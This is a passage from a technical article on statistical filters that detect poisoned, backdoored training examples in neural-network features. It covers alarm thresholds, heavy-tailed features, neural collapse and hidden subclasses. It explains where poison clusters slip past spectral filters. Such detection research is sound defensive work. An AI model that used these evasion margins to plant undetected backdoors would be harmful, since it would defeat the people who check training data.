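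The filter was also useful with fewer poisoned examples, where the lemma's condition is stricter. It missed 57 of 250 marked airplanes, but the network retrained on the remaining data labelled only 2.0% of marked airplanes as birds, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

### Sample size and the eigenvalue alarm

The lemma describes a particular set of points. The iterative filters compare the top eigenvalue with a fixed threshold, so using them also requires knowing how large that eigenvalue would be in a clean sample. It can be large even if the distribution's variance is 1 in every direction.

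Take 5,000 points from a Gaussian with 512 independent features of variance 1. In a direction chosen beforehand, the sample variance will be 1 give or take about 0.02. The top direction is the result of a search over all 512 dimensions for the direction in which this sample happens to be most spread out. For n points with d features, the top eigenvalue is close to

(1 + √(d/n))²,

which here is 1.74.

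The usual alarm level is lower. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, report that the published code for the filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues uses 1 + 3τ·log(1/τ), where τ is the assumed contamination rate. At τ = 5% the level is 1.45, so the filter treats the clean sample as poisoned. The formula assumes many more points than features. The clean sample's largest eigenvalue falls below 1.45 only with more than about 12,300 points for 512 features, or about 98,500 points for 4,096 features, which is far more than CIFAR-10 has per label.

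After a false alarm, the filter deletes points and tests again, but this does not correct the mistake, because each deletion raises d/n and with it the eigenvalue that clean data would have. In Anderson and Phillips's tests, the filter kept deleting until very few points were left, and its error was several times that of a plain average.

They replace the alarm level with

(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²,

and set t to 10. For Gaussian data with identity covariance, they prove that the top eigenvalue stays below this level with probability at least 1 − 3·exp(−t²/8), provided that n is at least 16, d/n is at most 16 and t is at least 5. With t = 10, clean data set off the alarm about once in 90,000 samples at most. For 5,000 points the levels compare as follows.

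| Features | Top eigenvalue of clean Gaussian data | Old alarm level, τ = 5% | Corrected alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.24 | 1.45 | 1.57 |
| 512 | 1.74 | 1.45 | 2.14 |
| 2,048 | 2.69 | 1.45 | 3.17 |
| 4,096 | 3.63 | 1.45 | 4.19 |

The higher level lets more poison go undetected. Suppose a fraction ε = 5% of the 5,000 points form a cluster with the same covariance as the clean data, and let Δ be the difference between the cluster's mean and the clean mean. The true variance in the direction of Δ then rises from 1 to 1 + s, where s = ε(1 − ε)|Δ|². By a standard result on large random matrices, the sample's top eigenvalue is near (1 + s)(1 + d/(ns)) if s exceeds √(d/n), and otherwise stays where it would be for clean data. With 512 features, a cluster closer than about 2.6 standard deviations does not noticeably change the top eigenvalue, and one closer than about 4.4 does not set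 off the corrected alarm.

A cluster 4.4 standard deviations away moves the mean by only 0.22, while sampling noise alone puts the average of 5,000 clean points off by about 0.32. If an alarm missed the cluster, 250 poisons would remain in the training set. The spectral signatures filter avoids this problem because it has no alarm.

The corrected level still assumes that the clean covariance is the identity, so one clean direction with a large variance can set it off.

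Tran and colleagues also have a version of their lemma for samples drawn from a distribution. It raises the constant from 6 to 10, requires that no point lie farther from its group's mean than a fixed multiple of the typical distance, and needs a number of points of order d·log(n)/ε. With the 4,096 features that Hayase and colleagues used and 500 poisons among 5,500 points, that expression is about 390,000 before any constant factor, so this version doesn't help predict how the filter will do on a CIFAR-10 label. The original lemma, applied directly to the features at hand, doesn't require a minimum number of points.

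### Directions that look Gaussian and directions that do not

A defender might test the shape of the clean data, for example by projecting the features onto random directions and checking whether each projection looks Gaussian. This test misses most of the structure that matters to a filter.

Suppose the poison is a cluster 8 standard deviations from the clean data in 512 dimensions. A random direction is usually almost perpendicular to the line to the cluster, so the gap along it shrinks to about 8/√512, or 0.35 standard deviations, and the projection looks like one bell curve. The chance that a random direction lies within 60 degrees of that line is less than 1 in 10³⁰, so trying more of them does not help. The filter finds the cluster easily because it computes its top direction from the data.

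A theorem of Diaconis and Freedman, summarised by Meckes (2008) in *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit*, explains why this happens so generally. If the data vectors have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular, most one-dimensional projections are close to Gaussian whatever the structure of the data. The corners of a high-dimensional cube meet both conditions. Each coordinate takes only two values, but the corners' projections onto most other directions are close to Gaussian. Meckes also proves that the expected number of random directions needed to find a non-Gaussian one grows exponentially with the dimension, though her constants are too loose to give a useful number for 4,096 features.

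If the lengths of the vectors vary, the typical projection is a mixture of Gaussians of different widths, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) shows that Diaconis and Freedman's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient for this effect. Quantile plots along random directions can therefore reveal that lengths vary, but they reveal little about clusters. The effect weakens as one projects onto more dimensions. *A concentration theorem for projections* (2012) measures how fast, and suggests that the effect explains why Gaussian models often fit data in one to three dimensions but very rarely fit high-dimensional data.

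Searching for the least Gaussian direction leads to the opposite error, because even perfectly Gaussian data have non-Gaussian projections if the number of points is comparable to the number of features. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) reviews the known result that, with fewer than two points per dimension, there is almost always a direction along which every point lies on the same side of zero. A CIFAR-10 label with 4,096 features has 5,000 images, or 1.2 points per dimension. Even if its features were Gaussian, there would almost certainly be a direction in which every image has a positive value, although about half the values in a Gaussian sample should be negative.

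*Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) cites a 2018 result that one can find directions in Gaussian data along which the points resemble a non-Gaussian shape chosen in advance. There is a limit to how far such projections can be from a Gaussian. Huang and colleagues characterise exactly which of them a broad class of algorithms, including gradient-based methods, can find.

A defender can guard against this by choosing a direction on one half of the data and testing it on the other. With 5,000 clean Gaussian points and 512 features, the top direction of the first half has a variance of about 2.1 in that half, but its variance in the other half should be within a few hundredths of 1. A cluster of poison spread over both halves would show up in both, but a legitimate subclass would too, so this test can't distinguish them.

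No test on a finite sample can establish that data are exactly Gaussian. If we drew a trillion values from a Gaussian and then drew a sample of 5,000 from that list, the sample would almost certainly contain no repeats and would look just like one from the Gaussian, even though the list is a discrete distribution and the Gaussian is continuous. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (2022) notes that finite-sample tests of Gaussianity do not exist for two common measures of distance between distributions. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) calls the problem of verifying a Gaussian "fundamentally ill-posed".

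Both papers study learning algorithms whose guarantees depend on the data distribution, and they replace the full test with a weaker one. The tester must accept Gaussian data, and the algorithm's guarantee must hold whenever the tester accepts. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) describes the usual method as checking that the data's moments roughly match the Gaussian's. The eigenvalue alarm is a similar check on second moments, but its guarantee also requires the clean points to be stable, and the defender does not know which points are clean.

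### Testing data that may already be poisoned

The numbers in the comparison of birds and airplanes came from researchers who had added the poison themselves, so they knew which examples were poisoned. A defender sees only the clean and poisoned data mixed together and has to guess ε, σ² and Δ.

If the defender uses the top eigenvalue of the combined data for σ², the lemma's condition appears to fail for any ε below 5/6, however large |Δ| is. That eigenvalue is at least ε(1 − ε)|Δ|², so 6σ²/ε is at least 6(1 − ε)|Δ|², which exceeds |Δ|².

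Contamination can also hide the shape of the clean data. *The Sample Complexity of Robust Covariance Testing* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020) studies how many samples are needed to test whether a d-dimensional Gaussian's covariance is the identity. With clean data, the number grows in proportion to d, but if a small constant fraction of the data may be poison, it grows with d². For 512 features, d² is about 260,000. In the paper's construction, the poison cancels the clean data's deviation from the identity. For example, if the clean variance in some direction is 1.1 and 10% of the data is poison with variance 0.1, the combined variance is exactly 1.

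The hard cases in this proof spread the deviation over the whole covariance matrix. If the data deviated from a standard Gaussian in only one direction, on the order of d samples would be enough despite the contamination. A single compact cluster of poisoned samples is closer to that easier problem.

Testing a mean also takes more samples when the data are contaminated. With clean data, detecting that a Gaussian's mean is off by α takes at least order √d/α² samples. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) proves that under Huber contamination it takes at least order dε³/α⁴, which grows faster with the number of features, d. The bound holds even if the data are contaminated only when the mean is off.

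A small set of verified clean images would make the defender's task easier. Suppose someone has checked 100 randomly chosen bird images by hand and kept them out of the network's training. These are too few to estimate the top eigenvalue in 512 dimensions, because 100 Gaussian points with variance 1 in every direction would give an estimate of about 10.6 instead of 1. But the defender can find the top direction from the full data and measure the variance of the verified images along it to within about 14%.

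The verified birds can also show whether a suspicious cluster is a legitimate subclass. If the 500 airplanes were real birds, they would make up 9% of the label, and the chance that none of 100 verified birds fell among them would be about 1 in 14,000. For a cluster of 50 images, or 1% of the label, that chance is 37%, so finding none is weak evidence. The defender would need about 300 verified birds to reduce the chance to 5%. If the cluster made up only 0.01% of the label, the contamination rate that Han and colleagues cite for LAION-400M, the defender would need about 30,000.

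## Heavy tails in feature vectors

Real features depart most visibly from a Gaussian in the lengths of their vectors.

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied the lengths of feature vectors because a common method for detecting unfamiliar images worked well for some networks and badly for others. The method fits a Gaussian to each ImageNet class, with one covariance shared by all classes, and flags any image whose features lie far from every class mean. They set the threshold to accept 95% of ImageNet images and tested the method on images of objects outside ImageNet's classes. With SwinV2-B, a classifier with 87.1% accuracy, the method wrongly accepted 58.2% of these images. With ViT-augreg, a vision transformer with only 84.5% accuracy, it accepted 31.3%.

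### The length of a Gaussian vector

If the features of a class are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the squared length |h|² of a feature vector has

mean tr(Σ) + |μ|² and variance 2·tr(Σ²) + 4·μᵀΣμ,

where tr(Σ), the trace, is the total variance over all features. Müller and Hein prove this in a slightly longer form and apply Chebyshev's inequality to conclude that lengths rarely stray far from √(tr(Σ) + |μ|²). For 1,024 features, the number in SwinV2-B, with mean 0 and variance 1 each, the squared length is 1,024 give or take 45. The length is then 32 give or take 0.7, so nearly all vectors lie in a thin shell.

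The lengths of Gaussian vectors vary more if a few directions account for most of the variance. If ten equal directions accounted for all of it, the standard deviation of the squared length would be about 45% of its mean. Müller and Hein therefore compared the lengths of real feature vectors with those of vectors simulated from the fitted Gaussians. The simulated lengths varied little, but the lengths of SwinV2-B's real vectors varied much more, both between and within classes, and had heavy tails.

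Variation in average squared length between classes is not evidence of heavy tails. For any distribution, a class's average squared length is its total variance plus |μ|². The simulation used the correct class means but gave every class the same covariance, so the extra variation between the classes' average squared lengths shows only that some classes are more spread out than others. For a filter that inspects one label at a time, the relevant variation is within a class. Even there, part of the gap between the real features and the simulation could arise because a class concentrates its variance in fewer directions than the shared covariance does.

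Müller and Hein repeated the comparison with four vision transformers that have the same architecture but were trained differently. Feature vector lengths varied strongly in three of them. In the fourth, ViT-augreg, named after its data augmentation and regularisation, they behaved roughly as a Gaussian predicts. The related augreg2 starts from the same pretrained network but uses a different learning rate and augmentation in its final training stage. It is slightly more accurate, at 85.1%, but its lengths vary strongly. So a defender can't tell from a network's architecture or accuracy whether its features have heavy tails.

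### Heavy tails that pooling creates

A quantile plot shows the sorted observed values against the values a Gaussian sample of the same size would give. Gaussian data lie close to a straight line, while heavy-tailed data bend away from it at the ends. Müller and Hein subtracted each class's mean from its feature vectors, pooled more than a million of them, and made quantile plots for three directions. Features from SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another vision transformer, had much heavier tails than a Gaussian, while those from ViT-augreg stayed close to the line.

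Pooling classes can produce heavy tails even if every class is Gaussian. Suppose that, along some direction, half the classes have variance 0.5 and half have variance 1.5. The pooled data have variance 1, but about 0.055% of them lie more than four standard deviations from the mean, nearly nine times the Gaussian share. A filter applied to one class at a time would still receive Gaussian data.

Real classes differ in scale by about this much. To measure it, Müller and Hein compare the covariance Σ_c of each class with the shared covariance Σ. They compute

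(2·tr(A²) + tr(A)²) / (d(d + 2)), with A = Σ^(−1/2)(Σ_c − Σ)Σ^(−1/2),

and average it over classes. After rescaling the data so that the shared covariance is the identity, this is the squared difference between the class's variance and the shared variance of 1, averaged over all directions.

| Network | Score | Typical gap between class variance and shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 51% |
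| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 49% |
| ViT-augreg | 0.05 | 22% |

In the example with variances of 0.5 and 1.5, the score would be 0.25. With about 1,300 images per class, sampling noise adds only about 0.0015. Differences in scale between classes must therefore explain part of the heavy tails in the quantile plots, though the plots aren't enough to tell how much. Of the three measurements, only the spread of lengths within each class describes the data that a per-class filter works on.

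### Tails within a single class

Kurtosis is the fourth moment about the mean divided by the squared variance. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, so researchers usually subtract 3 and report the excess. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured it class by class for six networks trained or tested on ImageNet. The median class had the following excess kurtosis:

| Network | Excess kurtosis |
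|---|---|
| Swin-B | 2.07 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 1.10 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 1.09 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.04 |
| DINOv2 | 0.24 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.12 |

The ViT-B/16 here is the augreg version, so its exception also holds within classes. The analysis first removes the 512 directions in which the pooled features of all classes vary most. The numbers therefore describe directions of small variance, where Hayase and colleagues report that poison tends to separate from clean data. The analysis also uses only training images that the network classifies correctly, which probably leaves out some of the most extreme ones.

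Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, studied the directions of the class means, which Shin and Kim mostly removed. They projected the vectors of each class onto its own mean and onto the means of the 20 most closely related classes. They divided each projection by its standard deviation within the class so that differences in scale between classes could not be mistaken for heavy tails. They then fitted the upper tail with a Student t distribution, a bell curve whose tails shrink like a power of the distance. Fewer degrees of freedom in this distribution mean heavier tails. The table converts their exponents to degrees of freedom by subtracting 1.

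| Networks | Input | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | images | 3.1 |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt-L | images | 3.4 |
| DINOv3 ViT-7B | images | 3.5 |
| SSLAM, CED | sound clips | 6.9 |
| BERT, RoBERTa, ModernBERT (large) | text, masked word | 8.6 to 10.3 |
| OLMo2-13B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | text, next word | 9.2 to 11.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | images | 15.4 |

For a class of 5,000 examples, the expected number of points beyond a given distance from the mean, in one direction, is:

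| Distance | Gaussian | Student t, 7 degrees of freedom | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | Most that the variance allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 14 | 47 | 69 | 555 |
| 4σ | 0.3 | 11 | 31 | 312 |
| 6σ | 0.00001 | 1 | 9.5 | 138 |

Swin-B's excess kurtosis of 2.07 is about that of a Student t with 7 degrees of freedom, and the image networks in the table, apart from CLIP, have values close to 3. With tails this heavy, a cluster of 100 points at 6σ would still stand out, but a cluster of ten would not. In Gaussian data, even one point at 6σ would be suspicious.

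The two studies seem to disagree about ViT-B/16, whose features are nearly Gaussian in Shin and Kim's measurements but among the heaviest-tailed in those of Avidan and colleagues. The studies may have used different versions of the network, but they also measured different directions. Features can be close to Gaussian in most directions and still have a long tail towards the mean of another class. In DINOv3, "plate" is among the classes most closely related to "king crab", presumably because people photograph crabs on plates. If the poison consists of mislabelled images from another class, an unusual but correctly labelled image may lie in the same direction as the poison.

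The tails also grew heavier with model size. The degrees of freedom fell from 18.3 in the smallest DINOv3 vision transformer (21 million parameters) to 3.5 in the largest (7 billion). In the Qwen3 language models, they fell from 20.9 at 0.6 billion parameters to 10.4 at 32 billion. Measurements on small networks may therefore understate how heavy the tails are in large ones.

Avidan and colleagues also found that the tails affect predictions. Their formula for classification accuracy, which assumes Gaussian projections, overestimated the accuracy of every network they tested. To match the real accuracy, they had to inflate the spread of each class, by 32% for the largest DINOv3 model and 12% for Qwen3-32B. Across 36 networks, the inflation had a correlation of 0.90 with how heavy the tails were.

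### Single coordinates with huge values

A language model computes a feature vector for each token (a word or part of a word). In some models, a few coordinates of these vectors are very large. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a maximum of only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) uses a criterion from earlier work, which counts a coordinate as massive if its size is greater than 100 and also more than 1,000 times the median size in the same vector. The newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B does not meet this criterion, because its largest value, 132, is only about 184 times the median.

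Researchers disagree about where these values occur. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as concentrated at a single token position and almost unchanged between inputs. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that in Qwen3-4B the vector containing the huge value keeps nearly the same length and direction across inputs. But *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds them in every token's vector in the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models, and reports that they grow with model size. It also finds values of about 15,000 in ResNet-18, an image network.

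Subtracting the mean removes a huge constant value, but even a small relative variation in that value can harm a filter. A coordinate that averages 8,000 and varies by 1% has a standard deviation of 80, which could easily make it the direction of greatest variance.

The way the defender builds one vector per document can also create variation. Suppose a coordinate is 8,000 at the first token and 0 at all others, and the defender averages the vectors over the document. The average is 80 for a document of 100 tokens and 8 for one of 1,000 tokens. The top direction would then mostly measure document length. Using the last token's vector would avoid this if the huge value occurs only at the first token.

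### Where the tails come from

One cause of heavy tails is that many networks set negative values to zero. If a feature is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 before this step, the resulting feature has an excess kurtosis of about 2.4, and about 16 images in a class of 5,000 have values more than four of its standard deviations above its mean. If the Gaussian's mean is −1 instead, the resulting feature is positive for only 16% of images, its excess kurtosis is about 20, and about 83 images exceed the corresponding threshold. Both features are still sub-Gaussian because their upper tails fall off as fast as a Gaussian's, but values many standard deviations above the mean are much more common than in a Gaussian. The effect is weaker along directions that combine many such features.

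Features of real networks show this shape in several forms. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) plots feature values for ImageNet networks. Some resemble the positive half of a Gaussian, some a Laplace distribution (whose tails are exponential), and some a Gaussian with a spike at zero. In convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 and VGG-19, a Weibull distribution or something similar fits a single feature's non-zero values better than a Gaussian does. The tail lengthens with depth, and pairs of features tend to be extreme together. These fits cover a whole dataset, so pooling classes may also affect them.

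The other cause is that images differ in overall scale. Suppose each image's features are Gaussian, but the standard deviation is twice as large in every direction for 10% of the images in a class. Then in each direction the excess kurtosis is about 1.4, and about 11 of 5,000 points lie beyond 4σ. Almost all of these points belong to the 500 images with the larger scale, so the same images are extreme in many directions. A Student t distribution arises in the same way, from a Gaussian whose scale varies continuously.

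### What heavy tails do to the guarantees

A Student t distribution does not satisfy the sub-Gaussian bound at any scale ν, because its tails decay polynomially rather than exponentially. But its variance is finite above 2 degrees of freedom, so the bounded-covariance guarantee can still apply. If the defender knows the covariance, guarantees based on higher moments give error bounds between the sub-Gaussian and bounded-covariance ones. With 3.1 degrees of freedom, the third moment is finite but the fourth is not, so the error is of order ε^(2/3) instead of √ε. With 10 degrees of freedom, the order is close to ε^0.9.

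How much heavy tails hurt estimates of the mean depends on the contamination rate. The table below shows the earlier deletion experiment, in which an attacker removes the largest values of one feature, with results for a Student t distribution of the same variance added.

| Fraction deleted | Shift of a Gaussian's mean | Shift for a Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | Largest shift if the variance is at most σ² |
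|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.195σ | 0.187σ | 0.333σ |
| 5% | 0.109σ | 0.118σ | 0.229σ |
| 1% | 0.027σ | 0.041σ | 0.101σ |
| 0.1% | 0.0034σ | 0.0089σ | 0.032σ |

Heavy tails hardly change how far deleting 5 or 10% of the feature vectors can move the mean, but deleting 0.1% can move it 2.6 times as far as it would for Gaussian data.

Heavy tails affect the covariance more. Deleting the 5% of points farthest from the mean lowers the variance from 1 to 0.76 for a Gaussian, but to 0.44 for this Student t. The Student t also has an infinite fourth moment, so the guarantees for estimating an unknown covariance, a step that whitening requires, do not apply.

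Heavy tails also inflate the top eigenvalue of a clean sample. Suppose the 5,000 birds have 512 features with variance 1 in every direction, but the overall scale varies from bird to bird so that every direction follows a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Each vector adds its squared length divided by 5,000 to the variance along its own direction, and in more than half of such samples the longest vector alone adds more than 12. The top eigenvalue would be about 1.74 if the features were Gaussian. The bounded-covariance filter flags a sample when the top eigenvalue exceeds 9, so it would flag more than half of these clean samples.

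That filter would probably delete a few real birds and then stop, which does little harm and does not contradict its theorem. The spectral signatures filter has a bigger problem because it always ranks examples along the top direction. The 500 airplanes, 5 standard deviations away, add only 2.1 to the variance along their own direction. One odd bird would add more, so the top direction would point at that bird, and the airplanes' scores along it would be close to random. With 7 degrees of freedom, the longest vector would add only about 1.4, less than the airplanes add.

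This example is close to a worst case. Features can follow a Student t distribution along individual directions without whole vectors varying this much in length, because different images may be extreme in each direction.

### The case for Gaussian features

The best-known argument for Gaussian features starts from the last layer of a classifier. Lee and colleagues, who introduced the detection method that Müller and Hein examine, used it in 2018. Suppose the features h of class c are Gaussian with mean μ_c and a covariance Σ that all classes share. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of class c given h is

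μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½·μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c

plus a term that is the same for every class, where π_c is the fraction of examples in class c. A softmax classifier, the usual last layer, computes probabilities of exactly this form: a weight vector times h plus a constant. Since softmax classifiers work well, the features might be Gaussian.

The argument does not work in reverse. If each class has density g(h)·exp(w_c·h + b_c), then g cancels in Bayes' rule, and the class probabilities again have the softmax form for almost any g. Poisson counts, for example, give exact softmax probabilities. This form does rule out a power-law tail from one class towards another, because multiplying such a tail by a growing exponential would give the other class infinite total probability. Fits by Avidan and colleagues suggest that real features break even this rule, at least over the observed range.

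*GHOST* (2025), a method for recognising images of unknown classes, fits a Gaussian to each class, with a separate variance for each feature. It cites theoretical results in which the outputs of certain networks converge to Gaussians. Others have extended these results to some older deep networks, but *GHOST* notes that extending them to newer ones is complex. Such results typically describe networks with random weights, so they provide little evidence about trained features.

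Some direct measurements are more favourable. *The Gaussian-Head OFL Family* (2026) estimates the skewness and kurtosis of each feature within each class, for image networks and for DistilBERT, a small language model. It finds "moderate, but not extreme" departures from a Gaussian. *Exploiting Stability-Plasticity Asymmetry in Pretrained Detectors for Incremental Object Detection* (2025) plots histograms of selected features for two random categories, and fitted Gaussian curves generally match the histograms. But histograms mostly show the middle of a distribution. In a class of 5,000 points, a Student t distribution with 7 degrees of freedom puts only about 11 more points beyond 4σ than a Gaussian, too few to notice in a histogram.

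*Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) argues that, with many features and large samples, a standard test of multivariate normality can reject normality because of deviations too mild to affect the methods that use the features. The paper instead plots classes in two dimensions with t-SNE and checks whether they look like compact ellipses. This check cannot reveal heavy tails, because t-SNE keeps neighbours together but distorts distances.

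Shin and Kim measured how much wrongly assuming a Gaussian hurts the detection of misclassified images. They compared fitting a separate Gaussian to each class with a method that assumes no shape and uses only the distance to the 100th-nearest training example of the class. They scored each method by the probability that it rates a random misclassified image as more suspicious than a random correctly classified one. On Swin-B, the Gaussian scored 0.740 and the distance method 0.760. On ViT-B/16, whose features are nearly Gaussian, they scored 0.748 and 0.747. The heavy tails therefore lowered the Gaussian's score on Swin-B by about two percentage points.

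Training can also make features more Gaussian. The augreg recipe apparently does this as a side effect. Some recent self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, add a penalty that pushes random projections of the features towards a Gaussian. The penalty applies to the features of all images together, so it does not make each class Gaussian.

### Scaling vectors to unit length

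If heavy tails come from differences in the lengths of feature vectors, a defender can remove those differences by dividing each vector h by its length |h|. Müller and Hein did this for 44 ImageNet networks before fitting the Gaussians, and otherwise left the detection method unchanged. Averaged over networks and five sets of unfamiliar images, the share of these images that the detector missed fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. For SwinV2-B and images from outside ImageNet's classes, it fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Detection improved for 41 of the 44 networks. The exceptions were a ResNet-50 and two augreg networks whose features needed little correction. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10, the average over eight networks fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

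Scaling also brought the pooled quantile plots closer to a straight line and lowered the score for differences between class variances from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B. Part of the improvement therefore comes from making the class variances more alike. A filter that treats each label separately does not need this, so it may gain less from scaling, though Müller and Hein did not test poisoned data.

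*From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) examined each of the 64 features in unit-length feature vectors, separately for two classes of pixels. It found bell-shaped distributions that differed from a Gaussian mainly in being mildly skewed, rather than heavy-tailed. The features may have been close to Gaussian before they were scaled to unit length.

Scaling feature vectors to length 1 guarantees a sub-Gaussian bound with ν = 1, since every projection then lies between −1 and 1. But with 1,024 features, the average variance per direction is at most 1/1,024, a standard deviation of at most 1/32. A tail bound about 32 times wider than the data would hardly ever identify a point as poison.

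Scaling also discards any information in a vector's length. Suppose the clean birds are centred 10 units from the origin and the poison is centred 15 units from it in the same direction. After scaling, the two centres coincide. Such poison is plausible, because a trigger that strongly signals "bird" could push features further along the birds' own mean. Clean features also vary a lot in this direction. Avidan and colleagues compared each class's variance along the different class means in DINOv3 ViT-7B, and it was largest along the class's own mean in 93% of classes. In the attack that Tran and colleagues plotted, however, the lengths of clean and poisoned vectors overlapped heavily, so scaling would have lost little information.

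A detector that uses unscaled feature vectors can fail when those vectors are short. When Müller and Hein halved the length of unfamiliar images' feature vectors, the detector using SwinV2-B's unscaled features accepted all of the images. An attacker who could make poisoned examples produce short vectors might also evade such a detector.

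## Classes made of several clusters

A class may consist of several groups, each with its own centre, such as the breeds within "dog". The class can then differ from a single Gaussian cloud even if none of its examples is extreme. If a small group of clean examples lies far from the rest, a filter has no direct way to distinguish it from a cluster of poisoned examples.

One well-known finding suggests that training removes such groups. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers, covering three architectures and seven datasets. They continued for 300 or 350 epochs (passes over the training data), long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. In this late phase, the features of each class shrank towards the class mean, a pattern they named neural collapse. They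 measured it by

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C,

where Σ_W is the average covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, Σ_B† is its pseudoinverse (an inverse that ignores directions without variance) and C is the number of classes. The ratio kept falling after the training error had reached zero. The class means also moved towards equal distances from one another.

Under complete collapse, a filter could not separate airplanes labelled "bird" from the birds, because the network learns to give both the same label and would map them to the same point. In real networks some variation remains, and a filter that only ranks examples depends on its shape but not its scale. If every feature vector of a label moved 99% of the way towards the label's mean, the top direction and the ranking along it would stay the same.

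### What survives the collapse

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether a network's features still separate subclasses that its training labels don't distinguish. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five labels, pairing airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, for example, and trained a ResNet-18 on only those labels. By the measure above, the features collapsed into five clusters, but the two original classes within each cluster stayed apart, even after 1,000 epochs.

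To test how much of the original structure remained, they reduced each label's features to two dimensions with t-SNE and split them in two with k-means, a method that divides points into a chosen number of clusters. A linear classifier trained on these reconstructed classes reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test, about the same as a network trained on all ten labels. The test was somewhat generous, since they set the number of clusters to two and matched the clusters to class names in the way that scored best.

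Subclasses that look alike are harder to tell apart in a network's features. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five. When Yang and colleagues trained on the superclasses, the features of bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, as did those of crabs and lobsters, but bicycles and motorcycles both stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Separate subclass clusters appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older convolutional design. Yang and colleagues also prove that a small network trained on Gaussian clusters separates subclasses, but their theorem requires far fewer training examples than the cube root of the input's dimension, which is about 15 for a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 numbers.

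Many networks never come close to full collapse. *MahaVar* (2026) notes that full collapse needs prolonged training, although the trend toward it appears earlier. *The Sign Code* (2026) trained feed-forward networks of many widths and depths for 80 epochs on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In most of them, the scatter within classes still exceeded the scatter between classes. *BioCLIP 2* (2025), a model that matches images of organisms to the names of their species, shows no collapse after extensive training. Its features still vary within a species, in directions perpendicular to the differences between species.

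Collapse may also be limited to the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the features of a ResNet-18 do not collapse on CIFAR-10's test images, although Yang and colleagues cite another study that did find collapse on test data. A defender who estimates the clean variance from a small verified set kept out of training will overestimate it if that set's features are more spread out than those of clean training images.

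### Rare groups in ordinary datasets

Many ordinary labels contain unlabeled subclasses, as artificially merged labels do. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, trained networks on labels that each covered several groups, then clustered the features within each label without using the group labels. For each rare or difficult group, they found the best-matching cluster. Precision is the fraction of the cluster that belongs to the group, and recall is the fraction of the group that falls in the cluster. The last column is calculated from the other three.

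| Label | Hidden subclass | Share of label | Precision | Recall | Size of cluster, share of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-birds | Photos with a land background | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 24% |
| Land-birds | Photos with a water background | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 14% |
| Blond faces | Men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 38% |
| Digits 5 to 9 | The digit 8 | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 1.6% |
| Benign skin lesions | Lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 27% |

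The clusters reached these values in every training run for the birds and faces, in 80% of runs for the digit and in 70% for the lesions. Most of these subclasses occupy a distinct region that also contains many ordinary examples. For example, men make up only 14% of the cluster that contains most of the blond men. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from a large pretrained network instead, precision for blond men rose to 0.93 and recall fell to 0.68. The pretrained features gave worse final results on the other datasets.

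They also found that k-means and Gaussian mixtures often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. So they deliberately split each label into too many clusters and discarded the ones that looked spurious.

Some classes also form several clusters in recent models. *SubFlow* (2026) examined the 1,000 ImageNet classes in the features of DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels. A substantial fraction of the classes had two or more stable clusters, while many others formed one compact cluster. For text, *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) studied a classifier that separates malicious prompts from benign ones. The correctly classified benign prompts fell into three groups: long structured prompts, medium-length instructions, and very short tasks such as translation. The analysis used scores for how much each part of the network contributes to the decision,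 so it is only indirect evidence about feature vectors.

*Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) still represents each class as a single Gaussian in the features of CLIP, a model that links images to captions. It cites earlier studies that found this a good approximation. A single Gaussian can be accurate enough to choose between classes but miss a group that makes up 5% of one class.

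### A subclass adds variance just as poison does

Suppose a fraction α of a clean class forms a subclass whose centre lies a distance D from that of the rest. Along the line between the two centres, the subclass adds

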